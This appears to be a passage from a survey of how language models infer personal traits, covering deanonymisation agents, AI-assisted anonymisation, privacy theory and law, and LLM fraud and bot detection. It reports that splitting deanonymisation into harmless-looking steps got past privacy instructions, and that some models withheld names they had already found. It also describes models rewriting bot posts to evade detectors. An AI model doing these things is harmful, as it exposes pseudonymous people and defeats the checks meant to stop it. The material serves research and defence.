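A profile by the Gemini agent cost less than $3 but contained about seven false facts. Models without web access got almost nothing right, so the agents found this information online rather than in their training data. Academics leave unusually many traces online, but the agent also found roughly 68 facts on each of 30 volunteers from more varied backgrounds. The volunteers checked the results themselves and put the accuracy at 92%.

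Chen and colleagues also asked 60 people how invasive each tier felt. The ratings rose with each tier and were highest for combined patterns. But the participants disagreed widely about whether looking through someone's public information is an invasion of privacy at all.

### What a skilled investigator could already do

As with inferring traits, a skilled person could always have done this by hand, and Lermen and colleagues accept that their models use the same clues a person would. But they argue that the time and money it took used to protect people. Unmasking an account by hand can take hours, so investigators did it only for important targets. At two hours each, 10,000 accounts would take one person about ten years. The agent could process them for $10,000 to $40,000 and run the searches at the same time. An attacker also no longer has to decide in advance who is worth investigating,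 or guess who has left enough clues.

The reply is convincing, but an agent working at this scale would also make many mistakes. If it did as well on 10,000 accounts as it did on Hacker News, it would name about 6,700 people correctly and 740 wrongly. An investigator with one case can check a name before acting on it, but someone with thousands of names may not bother.

AI companies can instruct their models to refuse to identify people, with mixed results. In *AgentDoxx*, an instruction to protect privacy cut average accuracy from 75% to 22% on a sample of interviews, but in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found it. In *Profiling for Pennies*, a similar instruction blocked almost nothing, probably because the study divided the work into steps that look like ordinary reading and summarizing, while *AgentDoxx* asked the models outright to identify someone.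 Someone who runs an open model can also leave the instruction out.

In the blog post *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen recommends that websites limit bulk access to users' posts. Lermen also suggests that users ask whether a team of smart investigators could work out who they are, because if so, a language model probably can too.

### Rewriting text to hide the writer

Software that masks names and places leaves many indirect clues, as the 2023 test of Microsoft's commercial tool showed. Language models can recognize such clues, so they can remove them. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) have one model guess the writer's traits and explain its reasoning. Another model then rewrites the words that revealed those traits. The models repeat these steps until the guesses fail, up to a set number of rounds.

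One example is a comment by someone who walked over to see the "left shark" live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show in Glendale, Arizona, so the writer probably lived there. A model can hide the location by replacing "the left shark" with "a concert".

On 426 Reddit profiles, GPT-4 correctly inferred 87% of the labelled traits from the original text and 66% after the commercial tool had masked it. It inferred 45% after three rounds of rewriting by GPT-4 and 42% after five. Rewriting hid exact locations best. After three rounds, GPT-4 could infer only 1.3% of the cities, but it could still infer 46% of the countries. Some of the remaining guesses relied on stereotypes. In a post about shades of lipstick, the rewriting removed every mention of the writer's sex, but the model still guessed correctly that she was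 a woman. Preventing that guess would mean changing the subject of the post.

Fifty people rated rewritten and masked versions of made-up comments on a scale from 0 to 1. The rewritten versions scored 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.38 for the masked ones, and 0.73 for keeping the original meaning, compared with 0.47. The rewritten versions' score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three. The details that rewriting removes are often the point of a comment. For example, a story about the left shark is less funny when it is rewritten as a story about a concert.

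These tests measured only whether a model could infer traits. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether an agent with web search could find a name. They used 53 of Anthropic's published interviews that an earlier attack had linked to particular people, and ran three search agents on each anonymized version. They also measured how much useful content remained by checking whether a model could still connect facts about the interviewee with what that person said.

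| Method | Interviews re-identified, out of 53 | Content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and places (Presidio) | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One simple request to a model to anonymize the text | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting (Staab and colleagues) | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the new method | 2–7 | 76.1% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The random changes come with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much the output can depend on the original words. At the strongest setting, the changes that protected everyone also made the interviews useless.

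AURA first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the particular person, beyond a fixed list of eight traits such as age and job. It then masks the risky passages and replaces them with vaguer text, leaving the rest unchanged. Looking for these extra details seems to explain AURA's better protection. When Li and colleagues restricted AURA to the eight traits, agents re-identified about as many people as they did after repeated rewriting. AURA still kept more content (72.7% against 66.3%), but with only 53 interviews the true difference could be close to zero.

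When Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones, the models' average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%, but some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. The false details also make the interviews unreliable for research. Masking names lowered the average only to 62%, and in 85% of the interviews at least one of the 12 model set-ups still identified the person. The 85% figure matters more to the interviewee, because an attacker can try several models and needs only one to succeed.

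The number of details a tool removes is a poor measure of protection. *RAT-Bench* (2026) tests 12 anonymization tools and uses US census records to estimate the remaining risk. It points out that a tool can score well on that measure by deleting gender and large cities while missing dates of birth. In the city of 500,000, hiding a woman's sex would double the number of candidates, while hiding her job would multiply it by 1,000.

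### Whether people can spot the clues themselves

Many people would rather edit a message themselves than send it to another model to be anonymized. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such editing works in a study of 240 American adults. Each participant read four short, made-up online comments, each of which revealed one of eight traits. For every comment, they rated how likely a language model was to infer each of the eight.

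On average, participants recognized the revealed trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone choosing ratings at random. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). They averaged 0.58 on a second score that also gave credit for ruling out the other seven traits. Always answering "likely" or always answering "unlikely" would have scored 0.50.

The researchers then told participants which trait the comment revealed and asked them to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information, succeeded with 50%. Rescriber, a tool that looks for explicit personal details, succeeded with 24% at best, counting only the comments in which it found something to change.

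Many participants changed the wording but left the clue in place. One comment included the phrase "driving them around", which revealed that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant changed this to giving people rides, while ChatGPT removed the reference to driving. In another case, ChatGPT replaced the Residenz, a palace in Munich with a ghost story about an executed monarch, with "a famous palace", which still pointed to Munich. A participant did better by writing about an executed man at a local ghost story spot.

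In a close study of 124 rewrites, paraphrasing was the most common approach and worked 37% of the time, while replacing a detail with something more general worked 67% of the time. The researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successes and failures, so both figures are too high for rewrites as a whole, but generalizing probably does work more often than paraphrasing.

Hiding an identity is harder than the task in this exercise, where participants had one short comment to edit and knew which trait to hide. Someone with a pseudonymous account may have written hundreds of comments over several years. One might mention their job and another an unusual hobby, and neither would look risky by itself.

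## When an inference violates privacy

A person who posts hundreds of comments under a pseudonym chooses to publish each one. Anyone who profiles that person can argue that the text was already public, so deducing something from it takes nothing private. This argument has three premises: the person published the text, publishing it also publishes whatever a reader can deduce from it, and using public material never violates anyone's privacy.

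Reddit comments are public, but much of the data that models profile is not. People share their chats, searches and purchases with one company. Some of the data is about people other than the user, such as ChatGPT's saved notes about users' children and former partners.

The premise about deduction holds for simple consequences. Someone who writes that they were born in 1962 has more or less published their age. But the Melbourne commuter published only a complaint about a hook turn, and the model supplied the connection between hook turns and Melbourne. Most people are bad at foreseeing such inferences, which weakens the reply that writers should expect some readers to know such things. The adults whom Wang, Taft and colleagues tested did little better than chance at recognizing which trait a comment revealed, so it is hard to maintain that people chose to publish a fact they didn't know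 their words revealed.

The claim that using public material is always harmless is less convincing when someone records an inference or acts on it than when they only think it. A reader who guesses that a blogger is a nurse has done nothing wrong, and nobody could enforce a rule against guessing. But a company can record its guess, attach it to an account, act on it months later and sell it. Most people would object to someone following a stranger around town all day and noting every shop and clinic they visit, even though the follower uses only what any passer-by could see.

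### The norms of the setting

*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that surveillance in public can violate a right to privacy. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. Some norms govern which information is appropriate in a setting, and others govern where it may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a physician who may share a patient's symptoms with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name.

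A set of lecture slides, *Contextual Integrity*, describes each flow of information by five parameters: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information is shared, such as confidentiality). Changing one parameter can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. For example, a patient's blood test result can go to a specialist, but sending the same result to the patient's employer would violate privacy.

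Inference is hard to fit into contextual integrity because it creates information that nobody sent. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses data such as bare GPS coordinates, which seem to have no meaning and so fall outside the theory's norms. But with enough coordinates, a company can infer a home address or a weekly visit to a clinic. The natural fix is to treat the conclusion as a separate piece of information with its own norms. If a model infers from a question about recipes that the user has diabetes, for example, that conclusion would count as health information even if the question was trivial.

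The theory's reliance on established norms is a harder problem, because chatbots are too new to have many. People use them as doctors, search engines and friends, sometimes in the same conversation. In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum proposes judging a new practice by whether it serves the purposes of its setting, such as curing patients in medicine, but that helps only if people agree on which setting they are in.

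### Harmless facts that add up

Suppose that 2% of a shop's customers are pregnant, and that pregnant customers are five times as likely as others to buy each of three products: unscented lotion, a zinc supplement and large bags of cotton balls. If the purchases are otherwise independent, the odds that a customer who buys all three is pregnant are

(0.02 / 0.98) × 5³ ≈ 2.55,

which is a probability of about 72%. A customer who buys only one of the products has about a 9% chance of being pregnant, and one who buys two has about a 34% chance.

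None of these purchases is a secret, and none reveals much alone. The shop infers the sensitive fact by combining them, so a list of sensitive products would not protect its customers. This also undermines the argument from publication, because a person can publish each detail without publishing what the details reveal together. This is why the volunteer in *Profiling for Pennies* was shocked when an agent combined posts about cafés to infer a weekly commute and a family home.

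### Guesses that are wrong

Privacy usually concerns true facts, and a false guess reveals none. If a company wrongly labels someone an alcoholic, one could therefore say that it has treated them unfairly or defamed them, but has not invaded their privacy.

This is partly right, but the person still loses control over private matters. To correct the label, they may have to reveal their real medical history to a company that had no good reason to know it. Many American states have long recognized a related form of invasion of privacy called false light, in which someone publicizes a highly offensive and misleading picture of another person. But false light requires publicity, and a label in a company's database is usually not made public.

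### The case for guessing

The strongest defence of inference is that conversation depends on it. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out in the 1970s that speakers leave a lot unsaid and rely on listeners to work it out. If a man says he is out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner, the passer-by has inferred that he has a car and wants to drive it. A chatbot that refused to make such inferences would be tiresome to use and occasionally dangerous.

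People also want answers that fit their circumstances. When Monteiro and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to rate inferences about themselves, users tended to be more comfortable with the inferences they found more useful (a rank correlation of 0.61). But tailoring an answer justifies only the inferences that answer needs. It gives a company no reason to keep them after the conversation or use them for something else.

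### Three cases

A woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain and mentions that her 20-week scan is on Tuesday. The chatbot infers that she is pregnant and warns her against it, because doctors generally advise avoiding ibuprofen from about that stage. The inference helps answer her question and nobody else learns of it, so it is also acceptable under contextual integrity. Ignoring the clue would be worse for her. If the evidence were weaker, such as a question about nausea, the chatbot could write "if you might be pregnant" and give the warning without deciding whether she is. If she weren't pregnant, she would only have read one unnecessary sentence. But it would violate her privacy if the chatbot saved the inference and mentioned it later, when her mother was using the same tablet.

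Now suppose the company uses the same inference to sell her a pram. Charles Duhigg reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) that analysts at the American retailer Target used purchases of about 25 products to estimate whether a customer was pregnant. Target found that some women reacted badly to booklets full of baby products, so it mixed the baby coupons with offers for things like lawnmowers and wine glasses to make them look random. If a retailer has to hide an inference from its customers, it has good reason to think they would object.

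The chatbot company may choose the advertisement itself, without telling anyone else that she is pregnant. This use still seems wrong unless she agreed to it, though less seriously wrong than selling her name to the pram company. A defender could say that she got both good advice and a discount, but she shared the clue in order to get advice, and those terms didn't include sales. The inference can also outlast the pregnancy, so if she loses the baby, the advertisements may continue for months.

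In the last case, a man asks a chatbot several questions about tremors on behalf of his father. The company wrongly concludes that the man himself has Parkinson's disease and tells an insurer, which raises his premium. The argument from publication fails because he published nothing and there was no fact to deduce. The defence based on relevance doesn't apply, because the inference didn't get him a better answer. The transfer violates contextual integrity, and would even if he had the disease. The error is a separate injustice, because he pays more for an illness he doesn't have and probably never finds out why.

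### What users accepted

Monteiro and colleagues asked people about inferences from their own chats. The 18 participants were Americans aged 18 to 54, and 15 of them used language models every day. Software took up to 100 of each person's recent ChatGPT conversations, with at most four messages from each conversation. One OpenAI model extracted facts from the messages, and a stronger one drew conclusions from these facts and scored how sensitive those conclusions were. In a session of about 90 minutes, participants explored the results, rated some of them, were interviewed and sketched who should have access to what.

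Most reacted with curiosity. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one. Comfort with inferences that people found intrusive averaged 3.17 when they had expected them and 1.74 when they were surprised.

Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of the 34 inferences they rated inaccurate (65%), but with only 15 of the 166 they rated accurate (9%). The accurate inferences that made them uncomfortable included a conclusion about gender identity drawn from questions about legal records, and details of a researcher's unpublished work. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family.

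Participants also rated how comfortable they would be with three uses of each inference. The table shows average scores out of 5.

| Type of inference | The AI company improves later chats | Advertisers choose relevant ads | Other companies' tools act for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 3.75 | 2.58 | 2.34 |
| Interests | 4.17 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| Relationships | 3.11 | 2.09 | 2.03 |

These scores fit the verdicts on the first two cases, but the study paired each use with its own recipient, so it can't show whether people object to advertising or to advertisers having the inference. This matters because a chatbot company can choose the advertisements itself without sharing the inference with advertisers. The sample was also small, and people who find profiling disturbing are unlikely to upload months of chats for a study about it.

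Besides being able to correct wrong inferences and restrict the use of right ones, some participants wanted an inference that was useful for only one task to expire afterwards, and some wanted the company to ask before passing anything on. One wanted to check a tool's actions before trusting it. Monteiro and colleagues propose showing the user each new inference with the messages behind it, so that the user can accept or reject it before it affects later chats. They acknowledge that constant requests for approval could become a burden.

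### Advertising based on conversations

ChatGPT now provides a real example of the sales case. OpenAI began testing advertisements there in the United States on 9 February 2026, and they may now appear under answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system matches each ad to the current conversation and, if personalization is on, to past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks. OpenAI also says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

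| User's choice | What ChatGPT can use to select ads |
|---|---|
| Personalization fully on | The current chat, general location and language, past chats, memories and reactions to ads |
| "Past chats and memory" off | The same, without past chats and memories |
| Personalization off | The current chat, general location and language |
| Temporary chat | No ads in that chat |
| Ads-free version of the Free plan | No ads, but fewer messages and features |

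Turning personalization off therefore doesn't stop ChatGPT from using the current conversation. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* lists device type as another signal that remains in use. OpenAI says personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI doesn't place ads near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics, so ads for prams shouldn't appear in a conversation about ibuprofen. But this rule is about where ads appear, and OpenAI doesn't say on the help page whether a memory saved from a health conversation can help select an ad in a later chat about holidays.

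Clicking on an ad can also reveal something about a user's conversation to the advertiser. Advertisers can give OpenAI "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. If a pram seller asks for conversations about choosing baby names, anyone who arrives through the ad has probably had a conversation roughly like that. The seller can't be sure, because the hints are not exact keywords.

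Meta announced in October 2025 that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with Meta AI to choose posts and ads on its apps. Reuters reported at the time that users could opt out only by not using the assistant. Meta excluded conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics and sexual orientation, and did not apply the change in the EU, Britain or South Korea. People can adjust their ad preferences, but this only changes which ads they see and does not stop Meta from using their chats.

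Google has kept its chatbot and its advertising further apart. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Google does show ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, and can match them to what the user is asking. Users can turn off personalized ads in their Google account but will still see ads related to their searches.

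All these settings leave the decision to users. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that such schemes have a basic flaw because they assume people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they make it. Such understanding seems even less likely when the company hasn't yet drawn the inference.

### European law on inferred data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, so it applies to a model's conclusions about a user as well as what the user typed. It defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates someone, such as by predicting their health, finances or interests. Companies may profile people if they have a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. People can ask for a copy of their data and correct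 errors, and they have an absolute right to stop its use for direct marketing.

Article 9 sets stricter rules for special-category data, which companies may not process unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. One exception, which resembles the argument from publication, covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". But asking a chatbot how to perform a prayer does not make someone's religion public the way stating it on a public profile does.

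In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-184/20 that publishing information can count as processing special-category data even if the information reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, and the authorities would have put details from the declaration online, including his partner's name. Readers could have deduced his sexual orientation from the name, though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

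The Court went further in a 2023 case about Meta, holding that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even if it is only probable that the medicines are for the customer. The law therefore treats a false inference about someone's health much like a true one, which gives some support to the view that a false inference is a privacy wrong.

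Language models can deduce something sensitive from almost any long conversation, so a broad reading of these rulings would put nearly every chat history under the strictest rules. Even the helpful warning about ibuprofen would then require explicit consent or another exception. The Court hasn't said how strong a clue must be for those rules to apply.

Another ruling may help the man with the wrong diagnosis. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have serious effects. In December 2023 the Court held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply when a chatbot company's conclusion about someone largely determines what an insurer charges them.

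Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that these protections leave a gap, because the GDPR mostly regulates the data that go into a profile and gives people little power over the conclusions drawn from them. People can correct a wrong date of birth much more easily than they can disprove a prediction that they will be bad customers. The proposed right covers inferences that damage privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

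The insurer's conclusion about Parkinson's disease would probably fail every test, since questions about tremors are a poor basis for a diagnosis. The pregnancy inference behind the pram advertisement might be quite reliable, so the objection would have to be that a request for medical advice is not an acceptable basis for selling things. The EU has not adopted the proposal, but the rulings since 2022 have partly closed the gap for sensitive traits.

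### The digital omnibus and the AI Act

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. An early draft would have limited the strongest protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait, excluding traits deduced through profiling (Gibson Dunn, *EU Digital Omnibus Package*, 2025). It would have kept this protection for the statement "I am Muslim" but not for a pattern of visits to a political website, according to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*.

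The Commission dropped that change before publishing its proposal, so the Court's broad reading of Article 9 still stands. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chaired the group of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved" by the decision.

The rest of the package's GDPR changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had proposed to narrow. Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

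The most contested part is a new article on AI. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would automatically treat the use of personal data "in the context of AI" as a legitimate interest, so companies would not need consent. White describes the same provisions more neutrally, as clarifications that still require safeguards. Even on noyb's reading, a legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions in Article 9. The new article would therefore make it legally easier to infer that someone likes cycling, but not that she is pregnant, although the member states also want to allow some sensitive data in AI training.

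Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's separate law on AI systems, has banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. It has also banned systems that deduce religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data such as faces. The second ban doesn't cover a model that deduces the same traits from someone's messages, although Staab and colleagues showed that text can reveal a lot about its writer.

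The Act classes AI systems that assess risks and set prices for health or life insurance as high-risk, so they are subject to duties such as human oversight and accuracy requirements. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties for most such systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until then, the man with the wrong diagnosis has to rely mainly on the GDPR and insurance law. The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets more companies process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

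### California

California's privacy law explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, attitudes or abilities. The state's attorney general confirmed in March 2022 that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to these inferences, including those the business generated itself. The business doesn't have to reveal trade secrets, such as how its algorithm works.

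Under the attorney general's opinion, an inference that a business draws from public records for a profile also counts as personal information, even though the law generally excludes the records themselves. Consumers can tell businesses not to sell such inferences, and can limit some uses of sensitive information. The right to delete is narrower because it covers only information that the business collected from the consumer. A company may therefore have to delete a woman's messages about her scan but not its conclusion that she was pregnant.

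## Detecting fraudsters, bots and spreaders of false news

Companies also profile their users to find the few who are cheating, often by looking for behaviour that is unusual for a particular user. If a woman usually spends small sums near her home and her account sends £3,000 to a stranger at four in the morning, her bank may hold the payment and call her.

A detection system can look for suspicious content, suspicious accounts, or a suspicious change in a genuine user's behaviour. Each can occur without the others. An honest person may share a false story, and a fraudster may post only holiday photographs before using an account for fraud. A thief who steals an old account also gets its good reputation, so a sudden change in behaviour may be the only clue.

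In this work, language models classify messages, read account histories and follower lists, and write explanations for the staff who review alerts. They can also simulate readers' reactions to a news story, and a detector can use these reactions as evidence.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service has one million accounts, of which 5,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones:

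5,000 × 0.90 = 4,500 fraudulent accounts flagged

995,000 × 0.02 = 19,900 honest accounts flagged

Only 18% of the 24,400 accounts the detector flags are fraudulent, so most of the accounts the company blocks belong to honest people. The company could still truthfully advertise 98% accuracy, because the detector classifies 98% of all accounts correctly.

A second check of the flagged accounts can help a great deal if it uses new evidence, such as a phone call to the customer. Such a check might confirm 90% of the fraudulent accounts as fraudulent, and only 5% of the honest ones. A check that relies on the same clues as the detector will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes, and might confirm half of the honest accounts as fraudulent.

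| | Fraudulent accounts blocked | Honest accounts blocked | Share of blocked accounts that are fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% |
| With a second check on new evidence | 4,050 | 995 | 80% |
| With a second check on the same clues | 4,050 | 9,950 | 29% |

Even the good second check lets 450 more fraudulent accounts through and leaves nearly 1,000 honest people blocked. It is also expensive, because reviewing 24,400 accounts at ten minutes each would take about 4,000 hours. This is one reason companies want language models to do some of the reviewing.

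### Payments

Most payment companies look for fraud with gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees. According to *Reinforcement Learning of Large Language Models for Interpretable Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2026), such systems handle tables of data quickly and accurately but do not capture the meaning of text.

*Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2025) tested how well six open models could detect fraud when given single transactions from four public datasets. Google's Gemma 3-12B was almost useless, with F1 scores between 0.00 and 0.13. In one dataset it caught every fraud, but its precision rounded to zero, so nearly all its alarms were false. When the prompt also contained 20 similar past transactions, each marked as fraudulent or not, its F1 scores rose to between 0.59 and 0.79, though specialized classifiers were still better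 overall.

A customer's own payment history also helps detect fraud. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), by the same researchers, uses payment data from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, where two of them work. A language model reads a payment alongside the customer's recent ones and rates the risk from 1 to 5, and the system blocks anything rated 4 or 5. Once a week, another model studies the frauds that got through and proposes new rules. Ordinary software tests these rules on past outcomes and keeps the ones that work. The rules can only block payments rated 3 or release payments rated 4.

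The table compares several systems with CatBoost, a gradient-boosting program, on 16,140 payments over nine weeks. The company keeps the actual scores secret, so the figures are differences in percentage points.

| System | Precision | Recall | Share of fraud caught, by value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, retrained regularly | +4.2 | +4.1 | +3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, current payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | −35.7 |
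| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the customer's history | −0.9 | +5.0 | −7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with history and tested rules | +4.5 | +12.3 | +11.7 |

The full system clearly caught more fraud than the retrained CatBoost, but its tiny advantage in precision could be due to chance. It also blocked slightly more payments (6.1% against 5.0%), which explains some of the extra fraud it caught. The sample contained every confirmed fraud but only some of the honest payments, so precision would be lower in live traffic.

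The customer's history helped most during a sudden attack. In the eighth week, fraudsters made 206 coordinated small payments. Regular retraining didn't help CatBoost much, because its latest version predated the attack. Claude with the customer's history caught 38 percentage points more of these frauds than the original CatBoost, without having seen a labelled example of the attack. But on the most valuable frauds, it did 16 points worse than CatBoost until the researchers added the tested rules. For 36% of the payments in the sample, the customer had no earlier transaction to compare with.

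Rules need testing because a model that learns from its own notes can become far too suspicious. When Tan and colleagues let models write free-text lessons about past mistakes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 15% of payments and GPT-5.4 blocked 41%, although only 5% of all payments were fraudulent.

A company also learns much less about its false alarms than about the frauds it misses. Victims of missed fraud complain, but when the company blocks a payment, nobody finds out whether it was honest. *SR-Fraud* can therefore only estimate its false alarms. It studies payments that it rated just below the threshold and allowed, and makes the reasonable assumption that those just above it are similar.

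Claude took about 1.5 seconds per payment in the full system, compared with less than 0.1 seconds for CatBoost. In practice, a faster system therefore screens every payment and sends only the risky or ambiguous ones to the language model.

Honest behaviour also changes. *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, October 2026) reports a new source of unusual activity. A customer who lets an AI agent pay her bills may start logging in at odd hours from an unfamiliar computer, much as a thief would.

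### Scam calls

Account behaviour is less useful for detecting fraud when a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money herself, because the real customer is using her own phone and password, and only the payment may look odd. PYMNTS's *Authorized Fraud Puts Bank Intervention to the Test* (2026) describes banks using AI and behavioural analytics against these scams, because it is often too late once the customer has sent the money.

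The conversation with the fraudster may contain better evidence. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) trained small models to recognize the usual stages of a Korean scam call. The best scored 0.98 for detecting scams, 13% better than GPT-4o, a larger general model without this training. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (Eren, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models on 100 Turkish calls. The models did better with transcripts than with audio, and automatic transcripts worked about as well as ones corrected by a native speaker.

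A scam detector can score well and still give many false warnings. In *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), a model called MD-Judge missed only 4.5% of the scam conversations in one dataset, with an F1 of 0.90. These figures imply a precision of about 85%, so roughly one warning in seven was false. The proportion would be higher in real use, because scams make up a much smaller share of real calls than of a typical test set. Language models can also miss scams. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) cites earlier research that found low recall, biased data and invented details when language models judged phone calls.

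A correct warning may also fail to change what the victim does. *SCRIPTMIND* asked people to judge calls with no warning, with one warning when the caller turned to financial information, or with running predictions of what a scammer would say next. The single warning made no significant difference. The running predictions kept people suspicious for longer, although all the participants, unlike real victims, had been told that the calls might be fraudulent.

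### Bots

A social bot is an automated account that poses as a person. In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how language models could help both detect bots and hide them. Their detector used several versions of ChatGPT. One read facts about the account, such as its age and follower count, and others read its posts or the accounts connected to it. They all voted on whether the account was a bot.

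After training on just 1,000 labelled Twitter accounts, the detector reached an F1 of 0.915 on one dataset and 0.792 on a harder one, compared with 0.891 and 0.726 for the best earlier systems. The paper's headline gain of 9.1% comes from the harder dataset, where the detector still misclassified 23% of accounts. ChatGPT, without the extra training and reading only the posts, was right 57% of the time on the easier dataset.

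Feng and colleagues then had language models disguise the bots. The models repeatedly rewrote each post to seem more human, guided by a detector's score, and suggested which accounts the bot should follow or unfollow. In GPT-4's evaluation, the rewritten posts mostly kept their original content, so the bots could still spread their message. In the worst case, the F1 of an existing detector fell from 0.766 to 0.539. The new detector's accuracy fell by only 2.3% on average, but its confidence scores became less reliable.

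That study used models and accounts that are now several years old, but its warning about text has held up. *Account-history features for social bot detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared two simple detectors on 2,432 Twitter accounts. One used the account's text, and the other used facts such as its age, followers and username. Given one bot and one person, the text detector ranked the bot as more suspicious 83% of the time, and the account detector did so 98% of the time. When Katyal removed some of the links, hashtags and capitals that made the bots' posts look like spam, the text detector got worse, while the account detector was essentially unaffected.

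However, the account detector had an unusually easy task. Nearly half of the human accounts (46%) had a verified badge, so many probably belonged to celebrities or organizations. Someone who joined last month and has 12 followers looks much more like the bots in this dataset.

Bots also made up 43% of Katyal's accounts. The account detector's precision was 93%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the people. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) cites estimates that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts behave like bots. If one account in ten were a bot, about a third of the accounts flagged by Katyal's detector would belong to people.

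Bot operators can adapt to this method too, by buying or stealing old accounts or by running new ones quietly for a year. A stolen account has a genuine history, so a detector would have to pick up the change of owner. Detectors also tend to do badly on bots unlike those they were trained on. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a system on 13 datasets and tested it on two collected later. This is a more realistic test than splitting one dataset at random, because a detector in use always has to deal with bots that appeared after it was trained.

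### False news

Readers' replies can help identify a false story, since they often contain doubts or corrections. But a new story has few replies, and platforms may delete the most revealing ones. *DELL* (Wan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to generate replies instead. The model simulated users of different ages, incomes, politics and other traits, who commented on the story and replied to each other. Language models also analysed the story's emotions, framing and propaganda techniques, and a final model combined the resulting predictions.

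Simply asking a model whether a story was true worked badly, with an F1 of 0.46 on a set of Twitter rumours. *DELL* reached 0.82, but the best earlier method had already reached 0.80. The widely quoted 16.8% improvement from *DELL* was on a different task, recognizing propaganda techniques.

Simulated readers may not react to a particular story as real ones would, even when the model captures their community's general attitude. *Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) compared simulated comments on COVID-19 news with real ones from 207 Reddit communities. When the prompt named the community, Gemini 3.1 Pro became much better at reproducing the community's general attitude. But the share of individual comments with the right attitude rose only from 59% to 63%, and for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro it fell slightly.

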